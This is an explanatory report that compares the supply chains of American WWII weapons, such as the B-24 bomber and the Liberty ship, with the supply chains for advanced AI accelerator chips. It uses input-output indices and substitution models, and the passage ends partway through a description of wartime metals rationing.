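# Supply chains for advanced chips compared with those for American weapons in the Second World War

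## What supply-chain depth means, and what is being compared

A supply chain is the sequence of firms and production steps that turns raw materials into a finished product. The United States rapidly expanded its supply chains for weapons between 1940 and 1944. Its factories made nearly 16 times as many military planes in 1944 as in 1940, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. Mobilization is the usual word for such an effort, in which a government redirects a large share of national industry to one urgent purpose. In *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, Harrison (2026) says mobilization depends on economic strength, workforce, industrial capacity and political will, and warns that any one of these can become the bottleneck.

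A similar expansion is now conceivable for compute, the total processing capacity of the chips available to train and run AI systems. Firms in several countries help make the most advanced of these chips, and some of those firms have no rival that can do the same work. Could one country repeat the surge of 1940–1944 with AI chips if it lost its allied inputs? These inputs include parts, materials and machines bought from friendly countries, as well as the engineers who fly in to repair the machines.

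### A bomber and an AI accelerator

The Consolidated B-24 Liberator was a four-engined heavy bomber and, as Benitez (2026), in *The Davis Wing, the B-24 Liberator, and the Self-Made Bet*, points out, the American military aircraft that factories built in the largest numbers during the war. It had a wingspan of 110 feet, weighed 56,000 pounds loaded and cost $336,000, by the figures in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Consolidated B-24D Liberator*. Workers stamped and rolled aluminium sheet into shape and riveted the pieces together. A wartime film, which Hagerty's *Watch Ford's Willow Run plant churn out a B-24 every 55 minutes* describes, put the aluminium at 34,000 pounds per aircraft. Each bomber also took more than 300,000 rivets in more than 500 sizes, by the count in The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum's history of the Michigan factory where the Ford Motor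 Company built B-24s. (The film's count is 400,000.)

To build the B-24 on an assembly line, Ford split it into 11 major assemblies and then into 69 subassemblies, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart*. The same museum's *Flow Chart for B-24 Production at the Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944* shows that workers joined the fuselage to the centre of the wing and the landing gear, then added noses and tails on four parallel lines. They added the wingtips and engines on two lines, then finished and fuelled the aircraft on a single last line. Splitting the aircraft into subassemblies made it easier to supply as well as to build, because a subassembly can come from another building or company.

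An AI accelerator is a package of logic and memory chips built for AI calculations. One current model is Rubin, from the American chip designer Nvidia. Its two logic dies, each a single piece of patterned silicon, have 336 billion transistors between them, and it has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the logic dies. Rubin has room for eight stacks, which add another 2.5 trillion transistors, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*.

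Nvidia designs the logic dies, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them in a fab, a factory that builds up chips layer by layer on silicon wafers over hundreds of steps. Memory makers produce the HBM in their own fabs. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into one accelerator. For Rubin, TSMC uses a packaging process called CoWoS-L, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*. Server builders mount the accelerators in liquid-cooled trays, and the trays in racks.

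A product with more parts is not necessarily harder to supply. The bomber had hundreds of thousands of pieces, while the accelerator's main components are two logic dies and eight memory stacks. But stamping, machining and riveting could produce most of the bomber's airframe, and Ford could divide that work by subassembly. A chip maker cannot divide the work on a die in a comparable way, because every layer goes onto the same wafer on top of the one before.

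### Five properties that "deep" runs together

According to an NDU Press article (2025) urging an official definition of the strategic supply chain, Pentagon staff often misunderstand each other when a term is missing from the department's dictionary. "Deep" would also benefit from a definition, because people use it for at least five different properties.

The most literal measure of depth is the number of tiers. Tier 1 suppliers sell directly to the final maker, tier 2 suppliers sell to tier 1, and so on. For the B-24, Consolidated relied on as many as 100 subcontractors, some of which hired subcontractors of their own, so there were at least two tiers below the bomber plant. In the strict sense, however, supply-chain depth is the number of successive production stages between raw materials and the finished product. Hagerty reports that Willow Run made its rivets on site. Rivet-making was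 still a stage of production there, although no outside supplier did it. A vertically integrated firm, meaning one that performs several stages itself, can therefore have very few tiers beneath it and a chain just as deep as any other firm's.

The number of suppliers measures breadth. *The Production Record* cites one estimate of more than 162,000 subcontractors in the wartime aircraft industry. The Pentagon today buys from more than 200,000 suppliers, according to *Defense Supply Chains and Foreign Adversaries*, an article by Sayari, a company that sells supply-chain data. These figures cannot be used to rank the two eras because the first covers one industry and the second covers a whole department's purchases, but the wartime estimate suggests that production depended on far more than a few large firms. A high count also does not show whether a chain is robust. Additional suppliers protect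 a manufacturer if they make the same part, but if each makes a different indispensable part, the failure of any one can stop production.

The share of foreign supply is the proportion of an input that comes from abroad, and it can differ greatly between inputs. Before the United States entered the war, Time magazine reported that American makers of machine tools, the lathes and mills that cut metal parts, normally exported 20–25% of their output. Other allies relied on America for this input.

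An input is single-source if only one firm, or firms in only one country, can currently supply it to the required standard, whether or not it is imported. The usual example is the EUV lithography machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells it. Geographic concentration can have the same effect as a monopoly. A researcher at the bureau for Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park suggested that one missile strike there could halt iPhone production for several years and cut world output by 6–10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection*. This was an official's warning during a debate over air defence, and the loss would depend heavily on how fast plants elsewhere could respond.

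Buyers can avoid depending on a single producer by having a second source, another producer able to make the same part, often under licence. The National WWII Museum lists four manufacturers of the B-24, and Kassel Mission's *B-24 Liberator Production Pool 1940-1945* gives the output of their five plants: 7,500 aircraft at Consolidated's San Diego plant, 6,792 at Ford's Willow Run, 3,034 at Consolidated's Fort Worth plant, 966 at North American's in Dallas and 964 at Douglas's in Tulsa. On those figures, losing San Diego, the largest plant, would have left four plants that built 61% of the total.

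However, the plants were less able to replace one another than the list suggests. Willow Run also shipped 1,893 kits, each holding 80% of the parts for a bomber, to Tulsa and Fort Worth for final assembly. That is nearly half the number of aircraft those two plants completed, so a fire at Willow Run would have disrupted production at all three. Repair crews could not rely on parts from another plant either. According to The World War II Multimedia Database, parts often could not be swapped even between B-24s from the same factory.

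Finally, substitutability is how easily production can continue with a different input, design or supplier. Economists measure it by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use two inputs, divided by the percentage change in the inputs' relative price. When the elasticity is zero, producers need the two inputs in fixed proportions, so a shortage of one limits output no matter how much of the other is available. Engineers can sometimes raise the elasticity by experimenting. At Willow Run, Ford replaced some riveted parts with castings. It also replaced soft metal dies, the tools that press sheet metal into shape, with hard steel ones. Critics expected the steel dies to damage the aluminium, but the dies turned out to be safe, more precise and longer-lasting.

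These properties vary independently, and they do not matter equally when foreign supplies are cut off. A ten-tier chain with several interchangeable producers at every stage could keep working without its foreign suppliers, provided the domestic ones had room to expand, while a two-tier chain that needs one irreplaceable foreign input could not. Whether a country can manage alone therefore depends more on whether it needs inputs that are foreign, single-source and hard to substitute than on how many tiers the chain has.

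### Four kinds of input, by what their loss does

How quickly a cut-off hurts, and whether it reduces output or only prevents growth, depends on the role of the missing input.

Losing a consumable stops output once stocks run out. Fabs consume helium, and Qatar produces roughly a third of the world's supply. RealClearWire's *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Iranian drone strikes knocked the Qatari plant offline on March 2, 2026, and that Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, said supply would take at least four to six months to return to normal. The commentary calls helium the least substitutable of the materials affected. A fab that holds one month's supply and loses all deliveries stops after a month. If it loses only a third of its deliveries, the same stock lasts three months at full output, which is still short of Kornbluth's range.

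Without spare parts and servicing, a factory's output falls. Suppose that 3% of its working machines break down each month and nobody can repair them. After a year 69% are still running, and after two years 48%. Managers can slow the decline by stripping idle machines for parts, if the parts fit. Owning equipment does not guarantee the ability to maintain it. Taiwan has an anti-ship missile meant to deter China, but Asia Times reported that a precision angle-measuring instrument used to launch it was sent to Qingdao, in China, for repair.

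Production equipment is different again, because losing the supply of it stops growth but does not reduce current output, at least until the existing machines wear out. Early in the wartime build-up, American officials knew that the country needed new plants, but most did not realise that the buildings would be useless without machine tools, according to the trade magazine American Machinist. Industry then made more machine tools between 1940 and 1943 than it had between 1900 and 1940. The surge in aircraft production therefore depended on an earlier surge one step up the supply chain, in a machine-tool industry that the United States already had.

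Losing know-how slows every attempt at replacement. Ford had money, floor space and more experience of mass production than almost anyone, but it started production later than most airframe makers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought. Some of the knowledge it lacked was simple once explained. Engineers from Consolidated had to tell Ford's that they could not drill oversized holes in aluminium aircraft parts to leave room for hand-fitting, as they could with car fenders, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020). Consolidated was also an American company, and its engineers wanted Ford to succeed.

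Equipment and know-how matter more in a surge than in ordinary trade disputes. A country that lost every foreign supplier of chip-making machines could keep its fabs running at the same rate and look healthy in that year's production statistics, but it would have no chance of multiplying its output. The categories also tend to fail together, because the firm that built a complex machine often also supplies its parts and trains its operators.

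### The common claim

Writers on American industrial policy often argue that the government could expand supply chains by order in the 1940s because they were short and domestic, but cannot do so today because they are long and global. *The Two-Front Illusion*, an essay about fighting in Europe and Asia at once, excerpted on the American political news site Hot Air, makes this argument bluntly. It describes the 1940s economy as vertically integrated, with foundries and tool shops close to the final assembly plants, so that a single region could cast, machine and assemble the engine block of a Sherman tank. It calls the modern defence supply network "transnational, multi-tiered, and opaque even to the Pentagon", and gives the example of a missile seeker that may combine wafers from Japan, detectors from France and firmware from Taiwan.

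Hacker (2025), in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet*, agrees that the conditions of the 1940s are "long gone" and that most current American weapons come from designs meant for multinational, just-in-time supply. But he also sees parallels with the 1930s, and he counts today's allies as an advantage as well as a risk. The largely domestic supply chain of the war years did not produce a quick surge in output. Hacker notes that planners expected mobilization to take 18 months, and that many items took two to three years to reach full production.

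On the chip side of the comparison, Marciniak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI depends on geographically concentrated supplies of advanced semiconductors, manufacturing equipment and specialised knowledge. He adds that accelerators depreciate quickly as more efficient generations replace them. If supply were cut off, installed accelerators would keep running but fall further behind newer hardware each year.

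In *The Myth of Allied Technological Inferiority*, an essay on military history, the pseudonymous Secretary of Defense Rock (2025) complains that debate about American industrial capacity relies on superficial analogies to the Second World War. The complaint is fair when a writer draws a lesson from the war without checking the record, but much of the record for this comparison can be checked.

Production and contracting records can show whether wartime chains had few tiers, and the official history's account of "several tiers of agreements" among aircraft subcontractors is evidence that they did not. Trade and raw-material statistics can help show whether those chains were domestic at every tier, which is a stricter test than whether final assembly took place in the United States. For chips, market shares and maps of suppliers can identify the single-source inputs. Counting tiers is harder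 in both periods. Sayari cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Pentagon still has inadequate information about its suppliers below tier 1. *The Production Record* also lacks exact figures, which it attributes to layered subcontracting.

People conclude from the contrast that no country could now surge production alone. That is a forecast, since no government has tried to do it without any allied inputs. The only evidence is indirect and comes from partial cut-offs, national programmes that aim at self-sufficiency, and estimates of the cost and time needed to replace each foreign input.

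## Measuring depth with economic statistics

Layers of subcontracting hide many suppliers, but economists can estimate the length of a supply chain without a list of the firms in it. They use input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry in a given year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, publishes an unusually long and detailed series that goes back to 1947.

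### From purchases to production stages

An invented economy with three industries shows how the method works. A mine buys nothing and sells $20 million of ore to a smelter. The smelter sells $50 million of aluminium to an aircraft plant, and the plant sells $100 million of aircraft to the air force.

| $ million | Bought by mine | Bought by smelter | Bought by aircraft plant | Bought by final users | Total output |
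|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ore | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Aluminium | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Aircraft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Value added | 20 | 30 | 50 | | 100 |

Value added is the difference between what an industry sells and what it buys from others. It covers wages and profits.

Fally (2012), in *Production Staging*, uses tables like this to estimate how many plants, on average, a dollar of a product's value has passed through. Part of an aircraft's value comes from the aircraft plant itself and has passed through one plant. The rest arrived in the inputs, and each of those dollars has passed through one more plant than it had when it left the supplier. Let μ_ij be the value of input j in a dollar of product i, and N_j the average number of stages for input j. The average for product i, summing over all inputs, is then:

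N_i = (1 − Σ μ_ij) × 1 + Σ μ_ij × (1 + N_j) = 1 + Σ μ_ij N_j

The mine has no inputs, so its index is 1. A dollar of aluminium contains 40 cents of ore, so the smelter's index is 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. A dollar of aircraft contains 50 cents of aluminium, so the aircraft plant's index is 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7. The chain has three stages, but the index is only 1.7 because half of the aircraft's value comes from the last stage and a fifth from the mine.

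Real industries buy from each other. Steel mills use electricity and power companies use steel, so economists write one equation per industry and solve them all together. Fally also proves that, in an economy without foreign trade, the average index for everything final users buy equals total output divided by total value added. In the invented economy, that is 170/100, or 1.7 again. This average does not depend on how finely the tables divide industries, which makes the early American tables usable even though those for 1947 and 1958 distinguish only 85 industries, against as many as 540 product categories later.

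### What the American tables show

American supply chains are short by this measure. Fally found a value-weighted average of fewer than two stages in every table he used up to 2002, except those for 1947 and 1958. The average fell by more than 10% over those fifty years, partly because Americans now spend more on services, which averaged 1.75 stages in 1992 against 2.19 for manufacturing. But it also fell, from about 2 to 1.6, when he counted only goods and left out petroleum.

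Fally had expected longer chains, and he tested whether the fall was an illusion. Price changes did not explain the long-run decline, although cheaper parts and materials would lower the index even if factories used as many as before. Correcting for trade changed the average by only about 1%, even though imports grew from 3.3% to 15.7% of the market between 1967 and 1992. A second index, based on how evenly value is spread along the chain, also fell over that period, from 3.01 to 2.45. He found that the decline reflected a growing share of value coming from industries close to the final buyer.

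Weighted by value, American supply chains had slightly more stages on average in 1947 than in 2002. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that supply chains were short in the 1940s and are long today, but it is weak evidence about weapons. By 1947 the country was at peace and no longer mass-produced bombers, so the table describes the wartime economy only approximately. A national average is also a poor guide to any one product.

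The index is a poor measure of difficulty, as its rankings by product show. Meat packing had the highest score in 1992, at 3.49 stages, followed by sausages, leather, cheese and butter. Motor vehicles scored 2.79, although car production is no easier to expand than sausage production. Meat packers score highly because they add little value to the animals they buy, so most of the price of meat comes from earlier stages.

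Fally found that manufacturing industries with more research and development tended to have fewer stages, with a correlation of −0.26. He attributes this to complex inputs being harder to buy from another plant, so manufacturers do more of the work in their own plants. The difference narrowed between 1967 and 1992, as research-intensive industries tended to gain stages relative to others.

Fally's published tables give no figures for aircraft, ships or semiconductors. They list the industries with the highest and lowest scores, a few kinds of motor vehicle, and averages for broad groups. An earlier version of the study, *On the Fragmentation of Production in the US* (2011), mentions aerospace as an example of something the index cannot capture, a complex assembly that needs many different components.

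### How far upstream chips are

A related index, upstreamness, measures in the opposite direction. It is the average number of stages between an industry's output and its final user, counting the final sale as one. In the invented economy, the aircraft plant scores 1, the smelter 2 and the mine 3. *Measuring the Upstreamness of Production and Trade Flows* (Antràs, Chor and colleagues, 2012) calculated upstreamness for 426 American industries from the 2002 tables. The mean was 2.09, and scores ranged from 1, for industries that sell only to final users, to 4.65 for petrochemicals.

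Their paper gives scores for the 20 most and 20 least upstream manufacturing industries. Cars score 1.0003, boats 1.03 and electronic computers 1.04, while alumina refining and primary aluminium together score 3.81. Aircraft, ships and semiconductors are in neither list, so their scores fall somewhere between breakfast cereal, at 1.06, and iron and steel mills, at 3.36, a range too wide to be of much use. The scores may also be less reliable than their decimal places suggest. In *Beyond Commodities and Industries*, Aroca, Dietzenbacher and colleagues argue that the usual way of calculating upstreamness seems to be incorrect, because it starts from tables that cross products with industries.

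Standard international tables put chips in the same category as the computers and phones that contain them. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* (Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues, 2023), an OECD working paper, separates the two. It combines detailed national tables from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia with trade data for the rest of the world. Those five economies together accounted for 75% of the industry's value added in 2018.

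One study concluded that the semiconductor industry was both the most upstream and the most geographically concentrated industry in its data. It was about as far from the final user as mining and basic metals were, and five economies produced roughly three-quarters of its value added. The United States and Japan together produced more than half of that value added in 1995 but only about a fifth by 2018. Over the same period, the combined share of China, South Korea and Taiwan rose from about a fifth to more than half.

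When a country's table did not show chips separately, Haramboure and colleagues based their estimates on figures from a country whose industry they judged to be similar. Each detailed national table also covered only one year, so the estimates may not reflect changes within countries over time. The general pattern is still hard to doubt because it also appears in the trade data, where the top three exporters accounted for more than 80% of memory chip exports in 2021.

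A high upstreamness score means that many other industries would suffer if chip production stopped. Chips make up about 8% of the final value of electronics, compared with 2% for coal, oil and gas. The score does not show what chip makers need, which a country trying to expand compute on its own would have to know first. Geographic concentration is more relevant to such a country because it implies that most countries would lose most of their supply if trade stopped.

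The OECD paper also suggests that no economy controls the whole chain and that even large national programmes are unlikely to change this. The first claim follows from the data, but the second is a judgement. The same data show that shares can change greatly, though this change took 23 years and happened while the producers were free to trade with each other.

### Why the index misses the risk

Fally's index does not measure how hard a supplier is to replace. Suppose the aircraft plant in the invented economy starts to buy a precision instrument that costs one cent per dollar of aircraft, and the instrument's own supply chain has an index of 5. The aircraft's index rises from 1.7 to just 1.75, even if only one firm in the world can make the instrument and the plant therefore depends entirely on that firm.

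Assembly, testing and packaging together add only about 5% of the value of semiconductors, according to figures that Haramboure and colleagues cite, but no chip reaches a customer without them.

The number of suppliers does not affect the index either. Buying the aluminium from a hundred smelters instead of one makes the plant safer. Replacing the aluminium with a hundred different parts, with the same total cost and the same number of stages behind them, makes the plant more fragile. The index stays at 1.7 in both cases. Fally borrows the terms "snake", for a chain in which each plant passes its product to the next, and "spider", for one in which many plants supply a single assembler. His index measures the length of a snake but does not count the suppliers in a spider.

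Wartime aircraft production was largely a spider, with subcontractors sending parts to a few assembly plants. Chip production is more like a snake, because workers build up each chip in hundreds of successive steps. But Fally's index counts plants, and those steps happen inside one fab, so they count as a single stage. Rivet-making at Willow Run would not count as a separate stage either, so the index measures something narrower than supply-chain depth in the strict sense.

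The index also treats foreign and domestic inputs alike. If the smelter moved to another country and kept selling the same aluminium at the same price, the index would still be 1.7. Fally assumes that an imported input has as many stages behind it as the American version, because the tables he uses do not show which inputs came from abroad. That is reasonable for a study of how firms divide up production, but it leaves out where inputs come from, which matters most when supplies are cut off.

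The most serious gap for this comparison is that national accounts treat a machine as an investment, not as an input to whatever it helps to make. Haramboure and colleagues therefore warn that their tables cannot show the effects of a disruption in chip-making equipment. An EUV machine that ASML sells to a fab counts as a final product, as did a lathe that an aircraft plant bought in 1941. The aircraft industry's index would hardly reflect the expansion of the machine-tool industry, on which the growth of wartime aircraft production depended.

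The index is still informative about small disturbances that affect every stage at once, though not about the complete loss of one input. Fally shows that if productivity falls by 1% at every stage, a product's price rises by about N%, and rising transport costs accumulate in a similar way.

### When a cheap input goes missing

To see what the loss of an input does, economists need a model of how easily producers can replace it. A common one is:

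Q = [a f^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − a]^(σ/(σ−1))

Q is output and f is the supply of the scarce input, each as a fraction of its normal level. The letter a is the input's normal share of costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The supply of everything else stays the same.

Suppose an input accounts for 1% of costs (a = 0.01) and 90% of it disappears (f = 0.1). If σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1. The term f⁻¹ is 10, the bracket is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 = 1.09, and output is 1/1.09, or 92% of normal. If σ is 0.1, the inner exponent is −9 and f⁻⁹ is one billion. Multiplied by 0.01, that is still 10 million, far more than the 0.99 for the other inputs, and output falls to 17% of normal. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1, output approaches f^a, which is 0.1^0.01, or about 98% of normal.

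The same arithmetic applies to a surge in production. If a government multiplies every other input by ten but cannot get more of the scarce one, the larger industry has only a tenth of the scarce input it needs. Output is then ten times its level before the surge, multiplied by the fraction that the formula gives for a supply of one tenth.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in output after a 90% cut | Growth in output if all other inputs grow tenfold |
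|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9.8 times |
| 0.5 | 8% | 9.2 times |
| 0.2 | 68% | 3.2 times |
| 0.1 | 83% | 1.7 times |
| 0 | 90% | none |

The input costs the same in every row, but as the elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.1, it goes from a nuisance to the limit on the whole programme. With σ at 0.1, a tenfold expansion of everything else raises output by only about two-thirds. The example also assumes the producer still gets a tenth of the usual supply. If the cut-off is total, so that f is zero, the formula gives no output for any elasticity of 1 or less. Only stocks, or a substitute good enough to push the elasticity above 1, would keep the factory running.

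Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at prices. When producers minimise their costs, a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If an input accounts for 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by about 1%. The danger with a cheap input that has few suppliers is therefore the loss of supply. Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost and is produced almost entirely in China. A large increase in its price would hardly matter to a chip maker, but chips that need gallium cannot be made without it.

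This argument also explains why value-weighted statistics are misleading here. They weight each input by its cost, which is correct for estimating the effect of a price change but can greatly understate the effect of a shortage.

The value of σ is hard to find. Input–output tables do not contain it, and it depends on the time available, because engineers who cannot replace a part this month may manage it in three years. Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate from outside chip making that a doubling of price would reduce the heavy rare-earth content of certain magnets by about 43%, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.8. If that elasticity held for an input with a 1% cost share, a 90% cut in the input would reduce output by only about 3%.

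The elasticity probably would not hold for so deep a cut. The savings Akimitsu describes come mostly from using less of a material within the same technology, which gets harder as the amount shrinks. Switching to another material is a bigger step. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, have about a tenth of the magnetic strength of rare-earth magnets. An elasticity based on how manufacturers respond to rising prices may therefore greatly overstate how well they could adapt to an embargo. For the inputs that matter most, such as rubber in the 1940s and lithography machines now, records of actual cut-offs are a better guide than an elasticity estimated in normal times.

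## How American aircraft and ships were supplied in the 1940s

Wartime records name firms and parts, so they show a particular weapon's supply chain better than national accounts do. The B-24 bomber's chain had at least seven stages. Miners dug bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Refineries turned it into alumina, a white oxide, which smelters turned into metal. Mills rolled, forged or extruded the metal into usable shapes. Factories cut and pressed these into parts, joined the parts into subassemblies and built the aircraft from those.

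### The B-24, traced upstream

Several essential aircraft parts came from only one or a few suppliers, all of them domestic. Pratt & Whitney, which designed the B-24's engines, and its rival Wright dominated American engine production in 1940, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official Army Air Forces history. Hamilton Standard told an Air Corps representative that year that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers. Cleveland Pneumatic Tool and Bendix made practically all the oleo struts, the shock absorbers in landing gear, and held all the patents. Sperry Gyroscope was the original supplier of gun turrets.

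The government bought engines and much other equipment from separate main contractors and delivered them to the airframe plants, so the official figure of 100 subcontractors for Consolidated's B-24 probably leaves out most of the firms that made them. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), a set of instructions from the agency that directed the war economy, treats such equipment separately from subcontracted parts.

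Instruments had their own supply chains. Nuclear Companion, a history website, lists suppliers for the B-29, the larger bomber that followed the B-24. They include a firm in Boston for instrument dials, one in Waltham, Massachusetts, for hairsprings and one in Danbury, Connecticut, for gyroscope assemblies.

Aluminium was the main material for aircraft, and in 1940 the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the only American producer. Supply was tight from the beginning. In early 1941 the Air Corps blamed late deliveries of the B-24D on shortages of aluminium alloy tubes and forgings, according to *The Production Record*. Aircraft plants could run short even when smelters met the planners' estimates, because the plants needed particular shapes that only some mills could make.

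The total quantity of aluminium was less of a problem by the middle of the war. The roughly 19,000 B-24s took about 327,000 tons, at 34,000 pounds each. *Strategic Materials in World War II* (Morgan, 1983), a US Bureau of Mines paper, puts American output at its 1943 peak at 1 million tons a year, so the entire B-24 programme used about a third of that year's output. But sheet and extrusions ran so short again in early 1945 that the Army Air Forces sent 1,000 soldiers on 90-day furloughs to work at Alcoa's plant in Tennessee.

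### The Liberty ship

The Liberty ship was a standard cargo ship that could carry about 10,800 tons. According to Morgan's figures, American yards completed 7 by the end of 1941, 597 in 1942 and more than 1,200 in 1943. The ship's supply chain was simpler than a bomber's. Steelworks made steel from iron ore and coal and rolled it into plate. Shipyards cut the plate and welded it into large hull sections away from the slipway, then lifted the sections into place and joined them. This let many crews work on one ship at once and freed the slipway sooner.

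The engine had its own branch of the supply chain, which ran from castings and forgings to an engine works. The designers chose a triple-expansion steam engine, a nineteenth-century type. It was heavier and less efficient than a turbine, but turbine and gear makers were busy with warships, and general machinery firms could build the older engine.

Officials still had to cut the shipbuilding programme in July 1942 because plate, glass, valves, turbines and engines were scarce, according to a textbook quoted in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). Steel plate came from the first stages of the supply chain and valves from a side branch, but a shortage of either could delay a ship.

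### Many suppliers in several tiers

Subcontractors made about 30% of the airframe weight that the United States produced during the war, and perhaps did 40% of the engine work, according to *The Production Record*. Some companies relied on them more heavily, and by January 1942 a few were subcontracting half their work. Boeing subcontracted more than 40% of its work on the B-17 heavy bomber in 1943, and Douglas subcontracted 40% of its output in 1944.

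Employment figures in the same history also suggest shares of about this size. In December 1943 the aircraft industry employed almost 2.1 million people. The main airframe, engine and propeller contractors employed 1.3 million of them, leaving about 800,000, or 38%, at subcontractors and vendors.

The estimate of 162,000 subcontractors is also open to doubt, because these figures would give each an average of only five aircraft workers. That average is plausible, since many were small machine shops and larger firms often did other work too. But the estimate may count a firm several times if it supplied several manufacturers. According to the Library of Congress' *WWII* guide to the official contract lists and its comments, the lists cover contracts above $50,000 and omit subcontracts, so they can't be used to check the estimate.

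The B-29 had thousands of subcontractors. Nuclear Companion's incomplete list of them has more than 200 entries and shows some of the tiers. In Scranton, Pennsylvania, the Wesel Manufacturing Company machined parts and built jigs, the frames that hold parts in position, for the Murray Corporation, which built outer wings for the assembly plants. Wesel was therefore a tier 2 supplier, and it had to buy its metal from another supplier.

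The list also shows that having many suppliers can hide a dependence on one. General Motors' Fisher Body division in Cleveland made 13,772 engine nacelles, the housings around the engines. At four per aircraft, that was enough for 3,443 bombers, or 87% of the 3,943 that the four assembly plants completed, by the website's figures. Other factories also made nacelles, but they could hardly have replaced Fisher's output quickly.

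The National WWII Museum's *Patchwork Plane* traces roughly 100 firms that contributed to the P-47 Thunderbolt, a single-engined fighter. A typical fighter had about 36,000 parts, not counting rivets, compared with 5,000 in a pre-war car. Republic Aviation designed and built the airframe but bought canopies, altimeters, fasteners and other parts from other firms. B.F. Goodrich supplied the tyres, and the United States Rubber Company began supplying some too when Goodrich could not keep up. S. S. White, a dental manufacturer, supplied flexible drive shafts of a kind it had developed for dentists' drills.

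The wartime supply chain was broad because many firms worked in parallel. It was also deep, since parts passed through several firms and metal went through several stages before reaching those firms. The breadth was partly a product of the war, as large aircraft companies had done little subcontracting before 1940 and feared that it would create competitors.

### How one producer became several

The supply chain could grow because manufacturers could copy most of its products. An established producer could hand over drawings, send engineers and license another company to make the product. Pratt & Whitney did this on a large scale. The P-47's R-2800 engine could come from Pratt & Whitney or from Ford, Nash, Chevrolet, Buick, Continental or Jacobs.

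Wright preferred to expand its own factories and keep control of final engine assembly. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* describes this as Wright's policy throughout the war, but there was at least one large exception. In Chicago, Chrysler's Dodge division built Wright's R-3350 engine for the B-29 in a plant with as much floor space as the entire aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941.

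Companies also built whole bombers that other firms had designed. In late 1940 the Air Corps decided that Consolidated could not build enough B-24s alone and brought in Douglas and Ford. The kits that Willow Run sent to Fort Worth and Tulsa were part of this plan, which called for 100 kits a month. Boeing licensed Douglas and Vega, a Lockheed company, to build the B-17, and the official history ranks the three among the most effective production teams of the war.

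Few monopoly suppliers accepted new competitors voluntarily, and officials often had to press them hard. Ford, Hughes Tool, A. O. Smith, Menasco and a division of General Motors eventually joined the existing makers of oleo struts, and four companies joined Sperry in making turrets. The established and new suppliers were all under American jurisdiction. The government was the industry's largest customer and paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Given this leverage, a supplier protected by patents and commercial secrecy could not hold out for long.

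New producers still had to learn the work. From 1939, Congress funded "educational orders", small contracts that let a company practise making an unfamiliar weapon before the military needed it in quantity. These orders did little for aircraft at first, because the War Department favoured other weapons and the aircraft industry objected to training car makers as rivals. The Air Corps eventually received $14.5 million for such orders, but $11 million of that came only in 1941, to prepare Ford, Chrysler and Hudson for bomber work.

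Many smaller firms preferred civilian business until the government restricted it. After Pearl Harbor they had little choice, and the variety of companies that took up aircraft work suggests that their skills were widely useful. For the B-29, the refrigerator maker Frigidaire made propellers, Singer made gun-sighting stations and the Sessions Clock Company made exhaust parts. Hudson, a car company, built 802 rear fuselages.

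Aircraft took less labour to build as manufacturers gained experience. A B-24 built in San Diego took 24,800 hours of labour in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later, including work on subcontracted parts. But a licence and a new building did not guarantee success. The boatbuilder Higgins received a New Orleans plant that cost more than $23 million, but it delivered only two C-46 transport planes before the war ended.

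In *Arsenal of Democracy*, Hacker (2025) attributes much of the wartime surge to conditions such as the country's reserve of convertible commercial industry, which was the world's largest, and the years it had to convert that industry before its costliest campaigns. He also notes that manufacturers simplified weapons to make them easier to produce and save scarce materials.

### Steel, copper and aluminium

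Ships, tanks, trucks and aircraft all used the same few metals, so officials could shift supplies between programmes. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, who oversaw the air forces at the War Department, complained that the Navy was still using aluminium for ships' galleys, lockers and soda fountains, and warned that aircraft would need more than 80% of aluminium production. Doing without aluminium was much easier in a ship's galley than in an aircraft wing. The Army Air Forces tried to develop combat and transport planes made largely of steel and wood, with disappointing results.

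The government first allocated materials through a system of priorities. Officials rated each contract, and manufacturers had to fill those with higher ratings first. Officials had an incentive to give their own contracts the top rating, A-1, and contractors passed that rating on to their suppliers. Soon so many orders had an A-1 rating that it was only a "hunting license", which let a manufacturer look for materials but didn't guarantee them. The government added higher ratings, which then lost their value in the same way.

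In November 1942 the War Production Board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan. It rationed steel, copper and aluminium by quantity. Landon-Lane and Rockoff set out how it worked:

1. Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of the three metals its programmes needed.
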